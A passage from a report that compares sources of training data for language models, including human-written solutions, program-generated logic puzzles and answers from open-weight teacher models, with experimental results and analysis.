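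They then had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, and sorted the versions into sets with low and high perplexity. Although the meaning stayed the same, models trained on the low-perplexity set did better in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-4's algebra answers, for example, Mistral scored 30.3 after training on the low-perplexity set and 23.1 after training on the other. The scores for Claude's low-perplexity sets are identical to those for its original answers, which weakens the test, because it may partly have compared originals with clumsier rewrites.

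A third experiment gives better evidence, because the content came from people and only the wording changed. Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style, and the researchers discarded rewrites that reached a wrong answer. With the remaining 74% of the GSM8K set, Mistral's score rose from 43.4 to 51.0, which closes nearly half of the gap to its score with GPT-4's data, without using any other model. In algebra, Mistral could correctly rewrite only 240 of 1,000 solutions. Training on those 240 rewrites gave a score of 19.6, compared with 17.4 for the human originals.

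Predictability therefore seems to explain a good part of the difference. But both students were already chat models, trained to write in that style, so a base model may have less trouble with human prose. A developer who already has human-written solutions can still try having the student rewrite them, which requires only a way to check the answers.

### Why worked solutions make poor reasoning traces

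Ren's students wrote short explanations, but human writing did much worse as a substitute for the long traces that reasoning models write. Du and colleagues recruited former competitors to solve 50 competition problems from an online mathematics forum. The researchers asked them for unusually full accounts of their thinking and told them not to copy the style of reasoning models.

The team also collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. Pass@1 is the average percentage of correct answers over 64 attempts, and maj@64 is the percentage of problems for which the most common answer among the 64 attempts is correct.

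| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| Human version 1: full explanations | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51 | 15.23 |
| Human version 2: headings for each phase | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04 | 13.28 |
| Human version 3: simple cases added | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88 | 10.94 |
| Human version 4: steps in order of discovery | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47 | 13.28 |
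| Version 4 after editing by a model, first prompt | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82 | 17.97 |
| Version 4 after editing by a model, second prompt | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03 | 15.62 |
| Chat model, instructions only | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26 | 14.84 |
| Chat model, instructions and sample traces | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.49 | 14.45 |
| No training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.38 | 13.28 |

None of the human versions clearly beat the untrained model with sample traces in its prompt. 20 QwQ traces were enough for a pass@1 of 17.10%, while the chat model's solutions gave 11–12% even with 50 to 100 times as many of them. Having the chat model edit its solutions to add doubts and checks didn't help either, and scores were between 11.10% and 12.36%.

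Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions failed because people usually write up a solution after they have found it, so the conclusion tends to come before the steps that led to it. A reasoning model might show that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that a second pair is equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the result may state it first and then prove it. The argument is valid but shows little of the search, so a student model trained to imitate it gets little practice in searching.

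This is plausible, but the fourth version was a direct attempt to fix the problem and it didn't work. One reason could be that reordering a finished solution can't restore false starts the writer never recorded. Recording people thinking aloud while they solve the problems would be a better test.

The traces themselves rule out several simpler explanations:

- Correct answers were unnecessary. Fifty QwQ traces with wrong final answers gave 21.21%.
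- Stock phrases such as "but wait" made little difference. The student still scored 18.70% after the team deleted the ten most common ones.
- Length doesn't explain the gap. QwQ traces with an average of 2,421 tokens were shorter than any of the four human versions and gave 19.67%.

The team also suspects that the mixture of human writing styles made the data harder for the student to learn from. Model editing raised pass@1 from 4.47% to as much as 10.03%, which fits both this suspicion and Ren's point about predictable text. But predictability can't explain why QwQ's traces worked so much better than the chat model's text. The chat model started from the same base as the student, so its text should have been easy for the student to predict. QwQ's traces seem to contain something about how to search for an answer that the volunteers' and chat model's solutions lack.

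The experiment covered only mathematics problems, and its fifty human solutions, all from one group of volunteers, are a small sample of what people could write. With only 256 test problems, the differences between the four human versions may be due to chance. The main comparison used only one size of student model because models with 7 and 14 billion parameters failed to learn long reasoning even from QwQ. QwQ also had an advantage in selection, because the team chose each of its traces from 512 attempts, while people wrote one solution per problem. This probably explains little of the gap, since wrong traces and traces of very different lengths worked about equally well. Du and colleagues remain hopeful that better human traces are possible, and they have published all four versions for others to try.

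### The price of a person's time

Even if people could write good traces, the traces would be expensive. The WebGPT contractors, most of whom had a degree, took around 15 minutes per demonstration, so 13,000 demonstrations would take about 3,250 hours. At an illustrative $60 an hour, each demonstration would cost $15. At GPT-4o's price in AgoraBench, a model could write an example of LIMA's average length, about 750 tokens, for less than a cent. A full account of how to solve a competition problem takes much longer than 15 minutes to write, and fewer people are able to write one.

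Developers can get more data from an hour of judging by having people rank several answers at once. Comparing two WebGPT answers took about ten minutes. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives a reward model 36 pairs to learn from. A model can also do some of the judging. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the crowd workers agreed with one another (82%).

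OpenAI bought demonstrations and comparisons from contractors it hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two specialist companies, Scale AI and Surge AI. Even a large dataset may come largely from a few people. Five contractors produced about half of the WebGPT data, and a small number of very active volunteers wrote much of OpenAssistant.

Buyers also need to know that a person wrote the text. Kilcher and colleagues tried to stop volunteers from copying responses from elsewhere, but concede that some may have used automated tools. Anyone can now use a chatbot to write responses, and the buyer would then pay a person's wage for model-written text, possibly from the provider whose refusal it was trying to work around. Paying by the hour, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, gives writers less reason to rush than paying per item, but it can't prove where the text came from.

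### Questions from people, answers from models

The results so far concern answers written by people. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested prompts written by people in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They started with a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, removed the toxic ones, and kept the first message of each remaining conversation. After removing duplicates, they had 453,889 prompts. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, then wrote new answers.

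The comparison data came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which open-weight models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The student model, Llama 3.1 8B, was evaluated on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Examples | Writer of answers to human prompts | Writer of Magpie data | Score with human prompts | Score with Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
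| 300,000 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |
| 200,000 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 49,052 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |

The comparison at 300,000 examples is weak evidence about the prompts, because the answers came from different models and scores varied by about 0.1 between repeated tests. In the other two comparisons, the same model answered both sets of prompts, and people's prompts led by about 0.6 or 0.7. However, the researchers chose the examples that scored best on an automatic quality check. For the smallest comparison they kept only about one in nine, and this selection could account for some of the lead.

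With the full datasets, two of three other student models also did better with human prompts. The third, OLMo 2 13B, scored 6.49 with human prompts and 6.85 with Magpie. The Magpie set contained conversations with follow-up questions, while the human set had only opening messages. With human prompts, OLMo did better on the first part of each test (7.50 against 7.16) but worse on the follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). The missing follow-ups are therefore a more likely cause of its lower score than the prompts.

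The source of the answers mattered even more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on people's prompts with the best of the chatbots' original answers from 2023, and 6.82 when trained with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the original answers came from GPT and Claude models, so a newer open-weight model more than made up for the loss of older closed ones.

Most public prompts are in English, but they can be translated for use in other languages. Ma and colleagues machine-translated their prompts into Japanese and had Gemma answer them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench after training on this data, against 3.85 after training on an existing Japanese dataset written by GPT-4. The new dataset was almost nine times as large, so the prompts account for only part of the difference.

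People are most useful for supplying questions, at least for general chat, and this is also the work they do most willingly. OpenAssistant received so many opening prompts that it held a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations contain only the first message. A company with a working chatbot collects prompts from its users without hiring anyone. MT-Bench provides no evidence on whether people write better prompts for difficult reasoning, but Du's experiment, like Olmo 3's mathematics training, used problems that people had already published. A developer who loses access to a frontier model can keep using all of these questions and needs a substitute only for the answers.

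## Data made by templates and programs

People write good questions, but their answers are expensive and often teach a student model less than another model's answers do. A program can write both the question and the answer, as long as a computer can check the result. No provider can refuse to supply the data, and once the code exists, each further example costs almost nothing.

### Templates, generators and formal search

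Programs make training data in three main ways. They wrap existing labelled datasets in templates, generate new problems with their answers, or search a formal system for provable statements.

The best-known template dataset is FLAN, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets and wrote about ten templates for each. A film review labelled "positive", for example, could become a prompt asking whether the reviewer liked the film, with the response "yes". A 137-billion-parameter model trained on these examples beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. But a template adds only an instruction, and the response is usually a word or short phrase. FLAN was one of the two academic collections that did slightly worse than OpenAI's human demonstrations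 on customers' prompts.

A generator creates the problem as well. It doesn't have to be able to solve the problem if it can work backwards from an answer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes down a random function, differentiates it and gives the student the derivative to integrate. Another fills in a Sudoku grid and blanks out some of the cells. A program can do these steps easily, even when the resulting integral or puzzle is very hard to solve.

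In formal search, the program also finds the theorems to prove. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University drew random geometric diagrams and had a deduction engine derive everything that followed from them. They then traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs to train their system, AlphaGeometry. About nine million of the proofs used an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that the theorem doesn't mention. Finding these constructions is the creative part of many geometry proofs. A small language model learned to suggest them, and the engine deduced the remaining steps. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier program had solved 10. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2 (2025),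 solved 42 of 50.

Geometry suits this method unusually well because the engine can derive the consequences of a diagram by itself. For other kinds of theorem proving, developers have often gone back to language models. *Reasoning Core* (2026) names DeepSeek-Prover as an example.

### Generating a knights-and-knaves puzzle

Knights-and-knaves puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the inhabitants say.

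A generator can start by drawing the hidden answer. Suppose it makes Ana a knight, Ben a knave and Cleo a knight. It then draws a statement for each person, true for the knights and false for the knave:

- Ana: "Ben is a knave."
- Ben: "Ana and Cleo are both knaves."
- Cleo: "Ana is a knight."

The hidden answer fits these statements by construction, but another answer might fit them too. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so for three people a solver can try all eight. Ana's statement rules out every answer in which she and Ben are the same type, which leaves four.

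| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Fits the first draft | Fits after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knave | knight | yes | yes |
| knight | knave | knave | no | no |
| knave | knight | knight | no | no |
| knave | knight | knave | yes | no |

Two answers fit the first draft, so the program rejects it and draws a new statement for Cleo: "At least one of Ana and Ben is a knight." Now only the hidden answer fits. The program puts the names and statements into a text template and stores the answer next to the puzzle.

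The number of people in the puzzle sets its difficulty. A puzzle with seven people has 128 possible answers. A program can check them all instantly, but a language model has to reason through them in text. Other generators have similar settings. *SAT-RL* (2026), for example, uses puzzles built from logical formulas and makes them harder by adding clauses and variables.

### What the programmer still has to supply

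A program can generate as many new puzzles as the developer wants, with exact answers, but only if its code is right. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) lists repairs to *Enigmata*, a suite of 36 types of puzzle from ByteDance and several Chinese universities. The crosswords contained made-up filler letters, so the researchers removed them. For two other types, the verifier accepted only one stored solution although others were valid, so a student model trained with reinforcement learning would have lost reward for correct answers.

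Programs can also produce unnatural wording. *Warm Up Before You Train* (Shrestha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated puzzle in which Lucas says, "Emily is a knight or Emily is a knave." This is true whatever Emily is, so Lucas must be a knight. A person would be unlikely to write such a clue, and the reasoning model that solved the puzzle kept going back to check for a trick.

The most serious gap is worked reasoning. The solver's record lists which cases fit and which don't, but doesn't show how to choose a promising approach or notice a mistake. A programmer could turn that record into sentences, but the sentences would still describe a mechanical search.

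### Generated puzzles with a model's reasoning

Shrestha and colleagues had the open-weight model QwQ-32B write a long reasoning trace for each of 4,500 generated knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people. They then fine-tuned several base models on the traces without removing the wrong ones. This method is a hybrid, since a program made the problems but a model wrote all the text that the base models learned to imitate.

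The smallest Qwen model in the table unsurprisingly improved on unseen puzzles, from 19.4% to 81%. The results on tests unrelated to puzzles are more interesting. HumanEval+ is an extended version of HumanEval, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Student | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
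| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8 → 54.0 | 32.5 → 47.8 | 29.2 → 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6 → 77.4 | 64.3 → 67.3 | 52.7 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 → 25.2 | 13.1 → 17.1 | 23.0 → 33.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.6 → 5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.7 → 11.0 |

At the prices the researchers paid for rented hardware, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model cost about $21, not counting the traces.

The gains depended on QwQ's traces. When an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B model wrote brief answers to the puzzles instead, the 3-billion-parameter student learned the puzzles, but its MATH score fell from 43.8% to 11%. Explanations printed by a program would be even more uniform than those answers, so they would probably do no better. Even with QwQ's traces, a higher learning rate risked overfitting to the puzzles.

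Shrestha and colleagues also trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. People had selected the questions for their quality from fields such as mathematics, physics and law. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers cut their own set of puzzles about liars to 1,000. With the puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B scored 51.8 on MATH, 35.1 on HumanEval+ and 32.9 on MMLU-Pro, against 53.9, 39.5 and 28.1 with s1K. These scores are strikingly close, though the comparison is not matched, because the traces came from different teachers and the learning rates differed.

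The researchers then gave the 3-billion-parameter student a short stage of reinforcement learning on real problems, with and without the puzzle training first.

| Subject | Real problems used | Base model | RL only | Puzzles only | Puzzles, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 100 | 43.8 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 50 | 32.5 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 61.8 |
| Physics (MMLU-Pro) | 100 | 24.4 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
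| History (MMLU-Pro) | 100 | 24.9 | 39.7 | 30.0 | 35.7 |

In mathematics, training on the puzzles and 100 real problems worked about as well as training on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set without the puzzles, which scored 63.2. In history, training on the puzzles hurt performance. The base model learned to give very short answers, which suit factual questions, while the model already trained on long reasoning kept writing longer answers than necessary.

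### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Reinforcement learning doesn't require traces, so a program can supply everything the training run needs except the student's own output. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SynLogic* with 35 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and a renamed version of knights and knaves. They wrote generators for 33 types and took the other two from existing datasets. They then trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on about 33,000 puzzles.

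DeepSeek had already trained the same base model on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model. The resulting model is a useful reference for performance gap recovered (PGR), although the amount of data and the training method also differ. KOR-Bench and BBEH test logical reasoning, and the last three rows are mathematics tests.

| Test | Base model | Puzzle-trained student | R1's student | PGR (%) |
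|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic's own puzzles | 1.6 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 163 |
| BBEH | 3.3 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 140 |
| KOR-Bench | 10.9 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 92 |
| MATH 500 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 52 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 31 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 72.6 | 22 |

Students trained on the puzzles scored higher than those trained on a strong teacher's data on tests that resemble the puzzles, but much lower on hard mathematics. Even BBEH isn't a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues took some of their puzzle types from it. They found no test questions in the training data, but a student trained on a type of puzzle has an advantage over one that wasn't.

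The gains over the base model also overstate how much the student learned from the puzzles. A base model often fails because it doesn't answer in a usable form, and almost any post-training fixes that. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.2 on MATH 500 and 57.5 on AMC 2023, nearly the same as the puzzle-trained student. In mathematics, the puzzle-trained student had a clear lead only on AIME, where the chat version scored 10.0.

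A better test of transfer adds puzzles to training that already covers the other subjects. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on mathematics and programming problems, with and without 17,000 puzzles, for the same number of steps. The puzzles added 10.1 points on BBEH and 6.4 on KOR-Bench, but only 2.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 1.3 on AIME and 1.2 on programming. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 1.3 points is less than half a problem. The puzzles did not lower scores in the other subjects, even though they took up part of the training.

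*Enigmata* reports that its puzzles still improved results on AIME and GPQA when ByteDance added them to the training of a larger model, the 200-billion-parameter Seed1.5-Thinking. Transfer was limited, however, as the suite's 32-billion-parameter student solved 32.8% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but only 0.6% of those in the harder ARC-AGI 2.

Transfer also depends on the student model, so testing only one can greatly overstate the method's benefit. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 generators and trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models on data from the algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators. Qwen2.5's score on MATH rose from 48.5 to 58.2, while Llama 3.2's rose from 45.1 to 46.2, which could easily be chance. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, which is also well within the margin of error.

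The same experiments show that transfer between types of generated problem can be uneven. Training on algorithmic tasks raised Qwen's algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9, although the training included no algebra. Training on algebra lowered its score on ARC-style puzzles from 6.5 to 4.2, and training on logic slightly lowered its score on games. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports a larger loss in mathematics, with AIME scores dropping by 3.9 to 5.0 points when ARC-AGI puzzles were added to a mixture of mathematics and logic problems.

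### More kinds of puzzle and better difficulty

Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators by hand and used them to test why puzzle training sometimes stops helping. One reason is poorly matched difficulty, because a student learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt or on none. Each generator therefore starts with its easiest problems, adds a harder level once the student gets 90% right at the hardest level in use, and drops the easiest levels as harder ones come in. With a fixed range of difficulty, students either ran out of useful problems or spent much of their training on unsuitable ones.

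The researchers also measured the effect of variety by training four models on problems from 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators and testing them on problems from 50 others. Results improved with each increase in the number of generators, even though a single generator could have produced unlimited data.

With all 400 generators, the method improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving from training on about 136,000 ordinary problems. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 GPU hours, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 GPU hours of continuing the original training.

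In a closer comparison with ordinary problems, Zeng and colleagues trained another model of the same size on either their generators or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. Training on the generators gave an average score about 2 points higher. Scores were higher on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and about the same on AIME. DeepMath-103K took around $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. The cost comparison unfairly favors the generators because the researchers put no price on their own work, but they publish the code, so other developers don't have to repeat that work.

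All these students are small by current standards. The method itself is spreading, and *TRON* (2026) applies it to problems with images.

### Abstract data before pretraining

Programs can also supply a small part of the data for pretraining. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained new models on meaningless sequences before giving them ordinary text. In one type of sequence, the model is given a random list of symbols and has to repeat it without duplicates. In another, it has to merge two lists.

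The researchers trained models on just 2.1 million tokens of these sequences before training them on 655 million tokens of web text, 1 billion of code or 1.6 billion of mathematics, and the models did better in all three cases. Adding more sequences did not always improve the results. The sequences also let models match the performance of ordinary training with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, though the mathematics result required 10.4 million tokens of sequences.

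The benefit came from the structure of the sequences, since shuffling the symbols in each one removed it in experiments with much smaller models. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The advantage also carried over to later tests of language, programming and common sense.

The largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 10 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than Olmo 3. A large model may well learn the same skills from ordinary text, which would shrink the saving. The sequences also contain no facts, so they can't replace web pages rewritten by language models.

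### Letting a model write the generator

A developer could also ask a language model to write the puzzles directly. *AutoLogi* (2025) has models such as GPT-4 write both the puzzles and the code that checks the answers. About 3% of the checks were wrong, and the paper warns that a weaker model may often fail to produce a usable puzzle. *Reasoning Core* adds that writing each problem with a model is expensive and gives less variety, though its developers are promoting their own generator.

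It makes more sense to have the model write the generator, as *ReSyn* (2026) does, because code written once can produce and check any number of problems. Zeng and colleagues tried this with frontier models in 2025 and went back to writing the code by hand. The models' instructions were sometimes ambiguous, and their verifiers didn't handle all the ways a student might answer. The models also struggled to design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

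Automated pipelines can improve on human-written puzzle generators. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (February 2026) used one to develop new versions of 30 of Enigmata's puzzle types. With nearly 8,800 puzzles in each set and the same number of training steps, a model trained on the new versions scored 5.5 points higher than one trained on the originals on BBH, an easier predecessor of BBEH, and 4.9 higher on AIME 2025. On BBEH the difference was only 0.9. A model trained on puzzles that *PuzzleClone* (2025) generated from formal specifications also beat a SynLogic-trained model on outside tests, but it used about twice as many puzzles.

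A developer who uses a frontier model to write a data generator depends on the model much less than one who uses it to write the data. The developer needs the model only until the code works, and can then publish the generator for others and keep running it even if the provider later refuses access to the model.

### Where programs can replace a frontier model

Programs can completely replace a frontier model for reinforcement learning on logic, arithmetic, planning and algorithms. They generate the problems and check the answers, and the student generates its own attempts. Liu and colleagues used R1 and OpenAI's closed model o3-mini to decide how hard their puzzles should be, but Zeng's method determines this from the student's own success rate.

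Programs can only partly replace frontier models when a student is taught to reason from demonstrations, because a program can make the problem but something else has to write the reasoning trace. Closed OpenAI models wrote the traces for Olmo 3's midtraining puzzles, but the results with QwQ suggest that an open-weight model could write them instead. Puzzles are a useful supplement in competition mathematics, but the SynLogic student's AIME score shows that they are far from replacing a strong teacher's data.

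Programs can't replace a frontier model for open-ended work. A generator can't check whether a story is moving or a research report is thorough, and Zeng and colleagues regard training on such tasks as an open problem. Adjusting the difficulty is also hard, because nobody has an equivalent of adding another islander to a logic puzzle. The same goes for most of what people ask a chatbot. A program could use a template to produce requests for letters of complaint, but a person or a language model would still have to write the letters.

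## Text and answers written by open-weight models

Open-weight models can write open-ended text that programs can't, such as letters of complaint. For answers without long reasoning traces, the best open-weight teachers have matched or beaten the closed models GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini in some comparisons, though GPT-4o did better in AgoraBench. Even very small models work well for rewriting web pages. The hard part is choosing a teacher, because neither size nor benchmark scores reliably predict which model will be a good one.

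### Choosing a teacher by trial

The most reliable way to choose a teacher model is to compare the candidates in a small trial. Each candidate answers the same prompts, which should resemble those the final model will face. The developer then trains a small student model on each candidate's answers and picks the teacher whose student performs best.

About 10,000 prompts may be enough to train a student model. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) trained students on 1,000 to 50,000 examples and found that the gains shrank beyond 10,000. Training a student with 7 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on two nodes of a computing cluster.

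The trial student should come from the same family as the final one. When Miranda and her co-authors repeated their experiment with other base models, the order of the teachers changed somewhat. The rank correlation between the orders ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, where 1 means the orders are identical. The student's size seemed to matter less, since the three teachers they retested with a 32-billion-parameter student finished in the same order as with the 7-billion-parameter one.

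### Twenty teachers and GPT-4

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models as teachers. Nineteen were open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4. The teachers answered sets of 100,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five base models with 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters on the answers.

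The tests were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two of the judged tests in AgoraBench. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the answer of one student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, to that of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The average uses the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Average |
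|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.01 | 19.20 | 13.1 | 16.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.70 | 16.09 | 13.7 | 14.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.31 | 13.93 | 12.4 | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.33 | 13.50 | 10.6 | 12.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.10 | 9.52 | 8.3 | 8.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.68 | 10.55 | 6.7 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4 | 5.70 | 6.63 | 4.8 | 5.72 |

GPT-4 came last by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues suspect that its answers were shorter, which would have trained the student to write short answers that the judge scored lower.

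Correcting for length raises the GPT-4 student's AlpacaEval score from 5.70 to 6.63 and lowers the Qwen2.5-72B student's from 21.01 to 19.20. The gap narrows, but the Qwen student still wins almost three times as often. If the correction works as intended, the judge's bias toward longer answers explains only a small part of the AlpacaEval result. However, the correction can't remove bias toward other stylistic features, such as headings and lists, and the Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected at all.

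The comparison also lacked tests with fixed answers, the kind that exposed the weakness of the models that imitated ChatGPT. It is good evidence that open-weight models could teach a pleasing chat style at least as well as GPT-4, but it provides little evidence about whether their students knew more or reasoned better.

### The Larger Models' Paradox

Xu and colleagues also found that a larger teacher often produced a worse student than a smaller teacher from the same family, which they called the Larger Models' Paradox. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was generally better than the 405-billion-parameter version. The researchers compare the largest models' answers to a college textbook given to a primary school pupil.

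If the problem is that the student model isn't capable enough, a larger student should do better. The next table gives the average scores of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest student in the study.

| Teacher family | Scores, from the smallest teacher to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B) | 13.74, 21.61, 21.10, 20.14, 30.99 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 14.25, 17.91, 16.30 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 17.45, 24.00, 25.00 |

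Xu and colleagues conclude that the paradox persists for Qwen and Llama. That is generous for Qwen, whose largest model was the best teacher by more than nine points. The paradox disappeared with Gemma. Some of the remaining reversals are also small. When the researchers trained the Minitron student on four different samples of 80,000 prompts, its average ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so a difference of about a point may be chance. The smallest teacher was the worst in every family, but above that size, larger teachers were not consistently better. This finding is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests, but it is still useful to a developer who would otherwise pay for the largest model.

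### Compatibility between teacher and student

To predict which teacher will work best without training any students, Xu and colleagues proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here *r* is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and *L* is the student's average loss on them before training. The loss is low when the text is already predictable to the student, which Ren and colleagues measured with perplexity. The constant β, which the researchers set to 3, controls how heavily the formula penalises unpredictable text.

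In a hypothetical example, one teacher's answers have a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, while another's have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.6. Their CARs are 12 / 4 = 3.0 and 10 / 2.8 ≈ 3.6, so the second teacher ranks higher despite its lower reward.

CAR predicted the order of the teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, but the reward alone reached 0.87. With a weaker reward model, the correlations averaged 0.80 with and without the adjustment, although Xu and colleagues describe CAR as the better of the two. The adjustment therefore adds little to the reward model's predictions. The high correlations are less impressive than they sound, because a reward model and the judges in these tests both measure which answers people are likely to prefer. For chat, though, a developer can reasonably score a sample from each teacher with a good reward model and run trials only with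 the highest-scoring teachers.

A reward model can also pick the best of several answers to each prompt, but this helped little, and such a small gain is rarely worth generating five times as much text. The Minitron student scored 13.9 with the best of five Gemma answers, 13.8 with a single random answer and 12.0 with the worst of the five.

### Teachers for other languages

Most of these tests are in English, in which every large model is fluent. Miranda and colleagues compared ten teacher models in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They trained 240 student models in all, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model for the main comparison.

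Their score for a teacher combines the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) with measurements of the data, such as the variety of the prompts, the predictability of the answers and a judge model's rating. An average teacher scores zero. The last column below shows PGR alone, averaged over the six languages.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Combined score | Average PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
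| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 | 95 |
| Aya Expanse | 32 | 0.706 | 110 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 | 72 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.546 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.461 | 84 |
| Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 | 114 |
| Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 | 76 |

GPT-4o mini, the only closed teacher, ranked sixth on the combined score and fifth on PGR. Granite 4.0, a small IBM model, ranked seventh on the combined score but first on PGR, which counts only the students' results. Its lead comes from one very good Arabic result. Without Arabic, Command A ranks first and GPT-4o mini second. PGRs for single languages range from −248% to 310%, so small differences between the averages mean very little.

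Neither a teacher's size nor its benchmark scores significantly predicted its combined score. The test of size had only 27 data points from nine models, too few to rule out a modest effect. Within each family, the larger models scored higher, so size is a poor guide mainly when a developer compares models from different families. For example, Llama 3.1 70B did worse than a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

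Measurements of the data itself, such as prompt diversity, length and the fluency of the answers, were a better guide to student performance. A simple linear model based on them had an R² of 0.664, meaning that it explained about two thirds of the variation. In AgoraBench, similar measurements explained about a third. The 180 data points included three repeats for every pairing of teacher and language, so the fifth used for testing may have closely resembled the points used to fit the linear model. Its predictions may be worse for a new teacher.

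Miranda and colleagues suggest choosing a teacher from the student's own family when nothing else is known about the candidates. Such a teacher came first or second for three of the four base models they tried. The exception was Llama, whose models were weak teachers in these languages anyway. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B wrote more accurate training data than a smaller teacher from the student's family, but the students learned no more from their data. Using the smaller teacher also cut the computation for generating data by 63% to 77%.

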